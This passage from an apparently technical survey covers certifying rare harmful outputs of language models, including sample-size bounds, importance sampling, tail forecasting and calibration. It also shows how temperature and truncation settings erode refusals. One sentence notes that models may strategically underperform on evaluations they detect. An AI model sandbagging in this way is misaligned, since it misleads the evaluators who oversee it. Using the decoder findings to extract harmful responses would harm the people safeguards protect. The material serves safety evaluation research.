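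The denominator is the expected number of samples in the tail. An evaluator with 30,000 outputs has about 300 for estimating the average of the worst 1%, but only three for the worst 0.01%. If $m$ and $s$ are equal, the standard error is about 8% of $m$ for the worst 1% and 82% for the worst 0.01%. Estimating both averages with the 8% error would take three million outputs.

### Repeated prompts and mistaken judges

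These calculations assume independent outputs, and evaluators often break that assumption by sampling several responses to each prompt or by writing many prompts from one template. Suppose Model B always responds harmfully to one prompt in 500 and never to the others. An evaluator who draws 30,000 prompts and one response to each is practically certain to see harm. An evaluator who draws 300 prompts and 100 responses to each gets the same number of outputs but has a 55% chance of seeing no harm. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of one in 10,000, although the true pooled risk is 20 times higher.

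Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If outputs come in groups of $m$ and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, the effective sample size is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Kaur notes that a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 25 cuts the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal size. In the example above, the correlation is 1 and each group contains 100 responses, so the effective size is 300, the number of prompts. The correction is an approximation for variances, and Kaur recommends modeling the grouping statistically to get a formal bound.

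Evaluators also have to say what they counted. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and reported only how many prompts led to at least one such response, so readers cannot work out how often a single response was harmful.

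Bounding the probability of harm for every prompt separately takes more samples. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries, or about 3.1 million per model. The share of queries with at least one harmful response rose from 0.3% under greedy decoding to 17.9% with repeated sampling for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. With repeated sampling, the share for Llama-3.1-8B was 74.0%. Even when none of a query's 10,000 responses is harmful, the upper bound on its probability of harm is still about 3 in 10,000.

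Figures like these are sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, then 63% of queries would appear to have at least one harmful response even if the model never produced any. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges make mistakes. People can check the few flagged responses, but they cannot read three million others to find harm the judge missed. If the judge misses half of all harmful responses, a clean sample of 30,000 supports a bound of one in 5,000, rather than the one in 10,000 it would support if the judge missed none.

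### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost of estimating a rare event by making the event more common and then correcting for the change. The evaluator draws responses from a second model, the proposal $q$, which produces harmful responses more often than the policy $\pi$ does. Each harmful response then counts in proportion to how probable it is under the real policy:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,\mathbf 1\{C(x,y_i)>t\},\qquad y_i\sim q(\cdot\mid x).$$

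The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every harmful response that the policy can.

Suppose, as an ideal case, that the policy responds harmfully once in 10,000 times, the proposal does so half the time, and every harmful response has the same weight, 0.0002. Then 500 samples from the proposal give an estimate with a relative standard error of about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need five million samples to match that. In practice, the weights vary widely because the ratio $\pi/q$ is a product over all the tokens in a response, so small differences per token multiply. A few responses with large weights can then dominate the estimate.

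Angell and colleagues therefore choose a proposal that is more likely to respond harmfully but otherwise stays close to the model under test. They report that they can match estimates from 10,000 plain samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts, and the advantage over plain sampling was greater for the rarer behaviour. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators usually cannot apply it to a commercial model.

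The smallest estimates are the least certain. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 plain samples as their reference, too few to measure probabilities far below one in 10,000 reliably, and they left out queries whose reference estimate was zero. Yet some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion. A proposal can also miss a kind of harmful response that the policy occasionally produces. The estimate will then usually be too low, and its spread will be too small to reveal the error. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to measure the failures that the proposal makes more common, but not the number needed to rule out all others.

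Angell and colleagues could study the effect of wording on a large scale because their estimates took little compute. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries and found that paraphrasing often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They checked this with plain sampling on 100 queries, drawing 100 responses to each original query and 100 to its most harmful paraphrase. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of queries with a harmful response rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase. It rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A certificate for one prompt therefore gives little assurance about the same request in other words.

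Red teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that lead to harm, also makes failures more common. Kaur points out that its value as evidence depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe models. Suppose a red-teaming campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Getting the same reduction from benchmark prompts would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response, if the harm rate were 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. If the campaign also found harm in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would divide the odds by only 1.5. These rates are illustrative, and developers rarely measure the real ones. When each prompt in a campaign builds on the last, a hundred prompts count as a single trial.

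### Rare prompts and deterministic models

The chance of harm can also depend entirely on which prompts the model receives. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small models with no sampling randomness would choose a particular token on random inputs. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

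Two of their methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that lead to the target token. Two others, called activation extrapolation, do not need to find any such input. They fit a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculate how much of it lies in the region that would produce the token. The better of these two splits each internal state into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Recombining the parts turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

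Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation because some rare inputs may be practically impossible to find. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. No feasible search can find an input that produces a given output, but the output's probability is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. A hidden trigger for harmful behaviour could be similarly hard to find. The experiments tested much simpler cases, with models of one to four layers, inputs made of independently drawn tokens, and a single token as the "rare behaviour".

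### Lower bounds without a confidence level

A language model's probabilities allow one kind of statement that holds with certainty. Once an evaluator has found a harmful response to a prompt, the model itself supplies the exact probability of producing it. If $F$ is a set of distinct harmful responses, then

$$\sum_{y\in F}\pi(y\mid x)\;\le\;\mathbb P(C>t\mid x).$$

Nazeri and colleagues use this to compute what they call sound lower bounds. Their program searches the tree of possible responses and prioritizes beginnings that seem likely to lead to harm. When a partial text is already harmful, the program adds its whole probability, including all possible continuations, to the bound and stops exploring that branch. A poor search makes the bound lower than it could have been, but still correct.

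One experiment set a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and restricted Llama-3.2-3B to the ten most probable tokens at each step, with a temperature of 1. Plain sampling found no harmful response, which gave a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of harm. The search gave a proven lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. The upper limit from sampling is more than 100,000 times this lower bound, partly because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 70 sampled responses.

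A lower bound above $\varepsilon$ proves that a model violates a chance constraint on that prompt, and any positive lower bound proves that it violates the almost-sure constraint. A low bound is not evidence of safety, because the search may have missed most of the harm. The proof also depends on how harm is defined. Most of these experiments counted a response as harmful if it contained a listed term, so a warning that mentioned the term would count too. A partial response can be counted as proof of harm only if nothing written later could make the full response harmless.

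### Forecasting from the worst queries

Sampling many responses to each query gives more information than a yes-or-no result because it shows which queries came close to failing. Jones and colleagues use this information to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the evaluation. They measure the probability that the model responds in some harmful way to each of several hundred queries, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities.

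Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of harm that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the maxima of large samples, gives reasons to expect that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)\;\approx\;a\,n^{-b}$$

for some positive constants $a$ and $b$. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation. Suppose that one query in 100 has a harm probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds, and the formula implies the same factor for every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is then about 1 in 460, and for the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

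Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, based on evaluations of 100 to 1,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead gave an average error of a factor of 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The extreme-value forecasts underestimated it 34% of the time, so they more often erred in the safer direction, by overestimating the risk.

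Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which a program can compute without sampling. In a smaller test with sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would have a harm probability above 50%. The importance sampling estimates could reduce the computation such tests need.

Angell and colleagues make a simpler forecast. If a fraction $F(\tau)$ of evaluation queries have a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is approximately

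$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

They discuss extreme-value theory but do not use it to extrapolate, so if no query in the evaluation exceeded $\tau$, the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. Their forecasts closely matched the results on held-out queries. However, they appear to have split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, so most of the held-out queries would have been rewordings of queries in the evaluation.

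Neither kind of forecast is a certificate. The extreme-value formula holds only far enough into the tail, and an evaluation of 1,000 queries may not reach that far. Jones and colleagues tested increases of at most three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six.

### Calibration after training

Developers can also use scored data to choose settings for a finished model, so that it meets a limit with a stated confidence. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, do this for system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places before every user's query. Their procedure has four steps:

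1. The operator writes several candidate system prompts and chooses a risk measure, a limit and a confidence error $\delta$.
2. The model responds to the same validation queries under each candidate, and a scorer rates the responses.
3. For each candidate, the program computes an upper confidence bound on the chosen risk measure.
4. It returns all candidates whose bound is below the limit. If there are none, the operator has to improve the model or relax the limit.

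With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the validation data, every system prompt that the procedure returns meets the limit. The risk measure can be the average, a quantile, CVaR or a measure of how unequally harm falls on different users. For quantiles and CVaR, the procedure computes an upper bound on the whole quantile function, then reads the quantile from that bound or averages the bound over the tail. Testing several candidates requires a stricter confidence level for each. With 20 candidates and $\delta=5\%$, each is allowed a 0.25% chance of error, which roughly doubles the number of clean samples needed, from $3/p$ to $6/p$.

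Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 queries. Their chance constraint allowed at most 7.5% of responses to have a toxicity score above 0.05. The system prompt with the highest average reward violated this limit on new test data, while the best one that passed the procedure met it. The guarantee assumes bounded scores, an unchanged sampling temperature, and validation queries drawn independently from the same distribution as users' queries.

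Chen and colleagues certify tail harm as people would rate it, although only an automatic score is available when the model is in use. Their method is a form of conformal risk control, which uses held-out examples to choose a cut-off with a known error rate. For each calibration prompt, the model generates several responses and people rate them. At any cut-off $\lambda$, the method keeps the responses with an automatic score below $\lambda$ and records the worst human rating among them. This rating never falls as $\lambda$ rises, so the method can raise the cut-off from its lowest value and stop before the upper confidence bound on CVaR exceeds the limit. In use, the system samples until a response scores below the cut-off, or declines to respond.

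The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the automatic score agrees with human ratings. Poor agreement makes the system less efficient, because it rejects more responses, but not less safe. As with Prompt Risk Control, the prompts must come from the same distribution as in deployment.

The main version of the method uses a normal approximation, so its confidence level is only exact in the limit of infinite data. Like the HC-RLHF test, it can fail when the data happen to contain no severe response. Chen and colleagues also give two versions that are valid for any sample size. The simpler one uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which allows the same error at every quantile. With $n$ prompts, it has to assume the maximum score for the worst

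$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the distribution. For $\delta=5\%$ and 6,000 prompts, that is the worst 1.75%, so the bound on the average of the worst 1% is simply the maximum score. To say anything about the worst 0.01%, this version would need about 184 million prompts. The other version uses Berk–Jones statistics, which give tighter bounds on extreme quantiles but take longer to compute.

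Chen and colleagues calibrated Llama 2 7B on about 6,000 prompts, and all three versions kept CVaR within the limit on held-out data. The smallest tail they tested was the worst 10%, or about 600 of the calibration prompts. An existing toxicity classifier stood in for human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it served as the automatic score. The result therefore confirms the statistics but does not show how the method would handle human disagreement or rare catastrophes.

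### What voids a certificate

These certificates apply only to the distribution of prompts that the evaluator sampled. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test prompts to those in deployment, a clean result places no limit on harm in deployment. All the harm could come from prompts that almost never appear in the test but make up most of the later traffic. Suppose a model always responds harmfully to one particular prompt, which makes up one in 100,000 of the prompts that ordinary users send. A test with 30,000 of these users' prompts has a 74% chance of a clean result, which would certify that less than one output in 10,000 is harmful. The certificate would be correct for ordinary users, but someone who knows the prompt would get a harmful response every time they used it.

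A bound on harm can fail after even a modest change in the queries a model receives. Zollo and colleagues computed an upper bound of 0.00078 on the median toxicity of responses to ordinary queries, but the actual median on queries written to provoke harm was 0.00083. They also developed a correction that estimates how much more common each kind of query is in the new traffic and selects scored examples to match. It gave a valid bound of 0.0154, about 19 times the actual median. The correction requires a sample of the new queries, though not their scores, so it cannot be used for attacks that nobody has seen yet. It also assumes that the model's responses to any given query are as harmful as before.

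A certificate also depends on the model behaving in deployment as it did in the test. Kaur points out that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect, and that a clean result is weaker evidence than the formulas imply if the model behaves differently when tested.

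## What sampling temperature does to each limit

Prompt Risk Control guarantees its limits only if the operator leaves the sampling temperature unchanged. The same condition applies to every limit on sampled harm, even where a paper does not mention it, because the text users receive depends on both the network and the decoder. The decoder is the procedure that turns logits into text, and its settings include the temperature and any rule for excluding improbable tokens. A network that meets a limit when trained and tested at $T=1$ may violate it at $T=1.5$.

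### One choice between refusing and complying

Suppose the first token of a response decides whether a model refuses a harmful request or complies with it, and the model complies with probability $p$ at $T=1$. Dividing the logits by $T$ has the same effect as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, explain. With only two options, temperature therefore raises the odds of compliance to the power $1/T$:

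$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T}=\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/T}.$$

The table applies this to a model that complies 0.1% of the time at $T=1$. Compliance has a harm score of 100 and refusal a score of 0.

| Temperature | Probability of compliance | Average score | Score exceeded by at most 1% of outputs (VaR) | Average of the worst 1% (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 0.005 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
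| 1.5 | 0.99% | 0.99 | 0 | 99 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 3.1 | 100 | 100 |

The average rises smoothly with temperature. The quantile stays at 0 until the probability of compliance passes 1%, at a temperature of about 1.503, and then jumps to 100. CVaR is 100 times the average up to that temperature. Above it, every output in the worst 1% is harmful, so CVaR stays at 100 even as the model complies more often.

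The temperature at which a limit fails depends mostly on how far below the limit the model was at $T=1$. A limit of 15 on the average of the worst 1% fails above a temperature of 1.06, a limit of 0.2 on the average score fails above 1.11, and a limit of 1% on the frequency of harm fails above 1.50. An evaluator who reports only the quantile gets no warning before the frequency limit fails. The frequency rises as smoothly as the average, so it is better to report than the quantile.

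Rare harm is more sensitive to temperature than common harm. A response with a probability of one in a million at $T=1$ has a probability of about one in 10,000 at $T=1.5$ and one in 1,000 at $T=2$. If the probability at $T=1$ is 30%, it only rises to 40% at $T=2$.

For the same reason, raising the temperature changes the mix of harmful outputs. An earlier example had two ideal policies, one under a limit of 0.04 on the average score and the other under a limit of 0.22% on the frequency of scores above 5. They had the same average and the same CVaR at $T=1$, but they differ widely at $T=2$ if each response is a single choice between a safe answer, one that scores 10 and one that scores 100.

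| | Average limit, $T=1$ | Average limit, $T=2$ | Chance constraint, $T=1$ | Chance constraint, $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs scoring 10 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Outputs scoring 100 | 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 80,000 | 0.02% | 1.3% |
| Average score | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 4 | 10 | 4 | 100 |

Both policies now exceed their own limits, by factors of 15 and 25. The policy trained under the average limit still produces few severe outputs, because they were so improbable at $T=1$.

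### When the most probable response is harmful

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable response more probable, whether or not it is safe. If a model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time at $T=1$, it complies 69% of the time at $T=0.5$ and always under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature to $T=2$ reduces the rate to 55%.

A pool of prompts can contain both cases. Suppose the model complies 60% of the time on 1% of prompts and 0.1% of the time on the rest. The pooled frequency of harm is 0.70% at $T=1$, 3.6% at $T=2$ and 1% under greedy decoding. It is lowest, at 0.64%, when the temperature is about 0.8. The model would therefore meet a pooled limit of 0.8% at $T=1$ but exceed it if an operator switched to greedy decoding as a precaution.

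Both effects may be present in the results of *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), in which Beyer, Scholten and colleagues sent harmful requests directly to Llama 3.1 8B. A single response was harmful on 16% of prompts under greedy decoding and 12% with sampling, though this kind of gap was not statistically significant across all their experiments. The worst of 1,000 responses was harmful on 61% of prompts at $T=0.7$ and 71% at $T=1$.

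### Whole responses and single tokens

A response usually involves hundreds of choices. The theory is simplest if the decoder applies the temperature to the whole response at once, so that it draws $y$ with a probability proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)^{1/T}$. For the ideal policies under each limit, this gives

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)^{1/T}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1/T}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\text{penalty}}{\beta T}\Big).$$

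Raising the sampling temperature to $T > 1$ multiplies $\beta$ by $T$, which weakens both the reward and the penalty on harm. It also flattens the reference policy, which makes harmful text more common before any penalty applies. The method in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) changes $\beta$ without changing the reference policy.

Sampling at $T=2$ can raise the probability of harm much more than doubling $\beta$ does. Suppose a reference policy responds harmfully 1% of the time, and a penalty cuts this to one in a million with $\beta=0.1$. If harmful and safe responses earn the same reward and each kind consists of a single text, doubling $\beta$ raises the probability of harm to one in 10,000, while sampling at $T=2$ raises it to one in 1,000.

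Cooling can also be interpreted as extra training. Tomihari and Sato (2026) show in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that whole-sequence cooling gives the policy that ideal RLHF would reach if it started from the current policy and used $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the reward. The weight on the KL penalty would be $T/(1-T)$, which is 1 at a temperature of 0.5. This reward is high for text that was already probable, and it does not measure harm.

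In practice, decoders apply the temperature to one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this gives a different distribution from applying it to the whole sequence, although people often assume the two are the same. To weight a first token, whole-sequence temperature raises the probability of each text that begins with that token to a power and then adds up the results, whereas token-by-token temperature adds up the probabilities first and then raises the total to that power.

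Suppose a refusal is always the same text, while 10,000 equally probable harmful texts share the 0.1% probability of compliance. Each harmful text then has a probability of one in 10 million. At a whole-sequence temperature of 2, its weight is the square root of that, about 0.0003, and the 10,000 weights add up to 3.2, against about 1 for the refusal. The model therefore complies 76% of the time. With token-by-token temperature it complies only 3.1% of the time, because the first token determines whether it complies and later tokens only select among the harmful texts. At a temperature of 0.5, whole-sequence temperature instead gives the lower probability of compliance, one in 10 billion, compared with one in a million for token-by-token temperature.

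Tomihari and Sato give the exact relation between the two:

$$\frac{\text{odds of complying, whole-sequence}}{\text{odds of complying, token-by-token}}=e^{(1-1/T)\,(H_{\text{comply}}-H_{\text{refuse}})}.$$

Here $H$ is the Rényi entropy of order $1/T$ of the possible continuations after each choice. It measures their variety and equals $\ln N$ for $N$ equally probable continuations. Tomihari and Sato state the result for cooling, but the same algebra holds for heating. In the example at $T=2$, the ratio is $e^{0.5\ln 10{,}000}=100$.

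Refusals tend to be uniform. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that, under greedy decoding, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals to one set of harmful prompts began with the same four words. Whole-sequence heating would therefore probably weaken refusals more than ordinary heating does. However, exact whole-sequence sampling is impractical because the decoder would need the total weight of all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly regenerating part of a text and accepting or rejecting the new version.

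With token-by-token sampling, the probability of harm at $T=1$ does not determine the probability at other temperatures. If a harmful response requires three choices with a probability of 10% each, its probability is 0.1%, as in the first example. At $T=2$, each choice has a probability of 25% and the response has a probability of 1.6%, about half of what it would be if the response depended on a single choice with a probability of 0.1% at $T=1$.

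Raising the temperature can even make the whole text less random. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model with two possible tokens and texts two tokens long. The two options for the first token are almost equally likely. If the slightly more probable one is chosen, the options for the second token are also almost equally likely, but otherwise the second token is almost certain. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the less probable first token more likely, which lowers the entropy of the whole text from 1.077 to 1.053. Harm could fall in the same way if the opening favoured at low temperatures leads to harmful text more often than the alternatives do.

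### Truncation

A decoder with top-p truncation samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With a top-p of 0.95, a refusal that has a probability of 99.9% is the only option in the set. The decoder never complies, so the average, the quantile and CVaR are all 0. The almost-sure constraint therefore holds on that prompt, which no finite penalty in training can achieve.

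The protection ends abruptly if the decoder applies the temperature before it truncates. At a temperature of about 2.35, the probability of refusal falls below 95%, so compliance enters the set and its frequency jumps from zero to 5%. The average score jumps from 0 to 5, and the CVaR of the worst 1% jumps from 0 to 100. If the decoder truncates first, compliance remains excluded at every temperature. Two programs with the same stated settings can therefore behave differently if they apply these steps in a different order.

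Top-k truncation, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, gives no such protection when $k$ is 20 and compliance is the second most probable option. Top-p can fail too. If a harmful text requires ten successive choices with a probability of 20% each, its probability is one in 10 million, but a top-p of 0.95 may exclude none of those choices. When the most probable response is harmful, truncation can remove the safe alternative. For example, if the probability of compliance is 60% and top-p is 0.6 or less, the model always complies.

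Truncation also makes high temperatures usable, which can raise harm. Suppose that at $T=1$, 100,000 nonsensical tokens share a total probability of 0.1%, compliance has 0.1% and refusal has the rest. Without truncation, the probability of compliance rises to 0.68% at $T=1.5$ but falls to 0.29% at $T=2$, where 91% of responses begin with nonsense. A decoder that excludes the nonsense complies 3.1% of the time at $T=2$. Howard and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, under its default top-p of 0.9, produced degenerate text in 70.5% of responses at $T=1.5$ and 99.97% at $T=2$. They switched to a stricter form of truncation, which kept the text coherent.

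### Experiments on temperature and refusal

Howard and colleagues tested seven models of up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks. They ran each prompt once with greedy decoding, then drew ten responses at each of three temperatures, 1, 1.5 and 2. For the prompts a model had refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% of responses at $T=2$ were still refusals, and the lowest figure for any model and benchmark was 84.0%. Some of the other responses were incoherent, which is a failure but not a harmful one. The table shows the share of initially refused prompts for which at least one of the ten responses was coherent and not a refusal.

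| Model | $T=1$ | $T=1.5$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

These shares show the direction of the effect, which was the same for every model. They are not rates of harm, because the benchmarks include harmless prompts that a model may have refused.

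The formula for a single choice roughly fits some of these results. On the JailbreakBench prompts that Llama refused under greedy decoding, 0.3% of responses at $T=1$ were not coherent refusals. The formula predicts that this share rises to 2.0% at $T=1.5$ and 5.1% at $T=2$, and the observed figures were 1.4% and 8.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it predicts a rise from 3.2% to 15% at $T=2$, but the observed figure was 6.6%. Truncation may explain part of that gap, because this model ran with a top-p of 0.8. Differences between prompts may explain more, since raising the temperature hardly changes the refusal rate on a prompt where refusal and compliance are already about equally likely.

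Howard and colleagues also looked at prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At $T=2$, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the responses to these prompts were harmful, depending on the model. They describe this as a low risk, but whether it is low depends on the limit. Four of the seven models would fail a chance constraint of 1% on these prompts, and all seven would exceed a limit of one in a million by a factor of more than 7,000. The prompts come from safety benchmarks, so the rate for ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

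Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses from one model to one prompt and found no harmful ones at $T=0.7$ and four at $T=1$. If both runs had the same number of samples and temperature made no difference, all four would fall in the $T=1$ run about one time in 16. This is weak evidence that temperature has an effect, but it shows that a test may find no harmful responses at one temperature and some at another.

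Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using four temperatures and five random seeds at each. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 7.8% at $T=0$ to 19.4% at $T=1$, but the overall rate of compliance was lowest at $T=1$, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that responses at higher temperatures may have been less coherent and so less useful to someone seeking harmful help. A limit on the frequency of full compliance would therefore have been easiest to meet at $T=1$, where a single response was the least reliable guide to how the model would respond to the same prompt with another seed.

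Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Larsen judges these numbers by how well the resulting labels agree with the majority label over all the samples. That is reasonable for deciding how a model usually responds, but it cannot support a limit on rare harm, because a prompt that produces a harmful response one time in five would still be labeled harmless by majority vote.

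Other experiments mostly find more harm at higher temperatures:

- In *SafeChain* (2025), a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters had its score for safe responses fall from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Top-p and top-k had no significant effect.
- *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a marked rise in harmful output above $T=0.8$ on one benchmark, and milder effects from truncation settings.
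- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared $T=0$ with $T=0.7$. The average harm score rose for every model based on Llama, but temperature had no visible effect on those based on Mistral.
- *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) finds that heating tends to make harmful answers more specific as well as more frequent, a change that a chance constraint with a single threshold would not register.

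The main counter-evidence comes from *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests. It used an optimiser to search for the temperature, truncation settings and repetition penalty that would make each of ten models most harmful. After ten steps per model, the settings had made little difference, although temperature mattered most. One possible reason for the mixed results is that these tests measure common failures, while the formula for a single choice predicts large relative changes only where harm is too rare for such tests to detect.

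Comparisons between models can also go wrong if each model runs with its own decoder settings. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) used the developers' default settings and lists temperatures of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1 for three models. If two models both had a 0.1% chance of complying at $T=1$, the one run at 1.1 would comply nearly 190 times as often as the one run at 0.6. Default settings are right for predicting what users of those defaults will receive, but they do not separate the effect of training from that of the decoder.

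### Setting limits that allow for temperature

One remedy is to apply the limit at the highest temperature users can choose. If each response depends on one choice between complying and refusing, and refusal is more probable on every prompt, harm only rises with temperature, so the limit also holds at every lower setting. A developer who wants at most 0.1% compliance at $T=2$ needs about one in a million at $T=1$. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty on compliance would have to be about 0.7 reward points larger than for a 0.1% limit applied at $T=1$.

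Testing at the highest temperature also requires fewer samples. About 3,000 harmless samples at $T=2$ support a bound of 0.1% on the probability of harm. If harm depends on a single choice, this implies a bound of one in a million at $T=1$, which would take three million samples to establish directly. The reduction depends on the assumption about how responses branch. If harm requires three equally probable choices, for example, the bound at $T=1$ is nearly two in a million.

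A network trained at a high temperature can meet the limit by doubling all its logits, so that sampling at $T=2$ gives the same text as $T=1$ did before. Users who raise the temperature to get more varied stories would then get no more variety than they had originally. A developer would therefore have to measure both harm and the diversity of responses to harmless prompts.

The highest temperature is not always the worst, as the examples with greedy decoding and nonsensical tokens showed, so a developer can apply the limit at several temperatures, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) fine-tuned a single model over a range of temperatures so that users could control an approximation to whole-sequence temperature. They wanted to improve the text, not its safety, but their result suggests that training over a range is practical.

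Certifying a range of temperatures takes more samples than certifying one, because each temperature needs its own test at a stricter confidence level. The same is true of certifying several system prompts. With five temperatures and a total confidence error of 5%, the total number of clean samples needed rises from about $3/p$ to $23/p$. The tests would still not certify the temperatures in between. Raising the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=1.1$ can multiply the probability of a one-in-a-million response by 3.5.

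Keeping the decoder fixed avoids these problems. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) mentions that some commercial models give users no control over temperature. This works for a company that runs its own model, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose any decoder. Even greedy decoding does not make the output fully reproducible. Larsen found that at $T=0$, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73% of prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B to 18%. The variation probably comes from rounding differences when a processor handles many requests together.

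Howard and colleagues propose a decoder that keeps refusals fixed and lets the temperature vary elsewhere. It works as follows:

1. The model begins a response under greedy decoding.
2. After each token, the program compares the text with a list of known openings of refusals.
3. If the text stops matching, the program discards it and samples a new response at the chosen temperature.
4. If the text matches to the end, the program returns the greedy refusal.

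The check usually needs only a few tokens, and it added 2% to 4% to the typical response time on prompts the model did not refuse. At $T=2$ it raised the share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten responses fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model. Most of the remaining failures began with refusals whose wording was not on the list.

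This decoder does not help on prompts where the greedy response is harmful, and it does not change the 0.72% to 1.40% of harmful responses on harmlessly answered prompts. Its output distribution also differs from that of ordinary sampling, so a developer who adopts it would have to test the limit again with the check in place.

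## What the axioms of risk measures require

Another way to choose between the average, the quantile and CVaR is to list the properties that any sensible measure of risk should have and check which measures have them. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) does this for financial losses. It proposes four axioms and calls a measure coherent if it satisfies all of them. The axioms are written for the value of an investment, where more is better, so the signs change for harm scores, where more is worse. Let $\rho$ be the risk measure, and let $C$ and $C'$ be two harm scores that depend on the same random events.

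- Monotonicity: if $C\le C'$ whatever happens, then $\rho(C)\le\rho(C')$. A filter that never makes a response more harmful cannot increase the risk.
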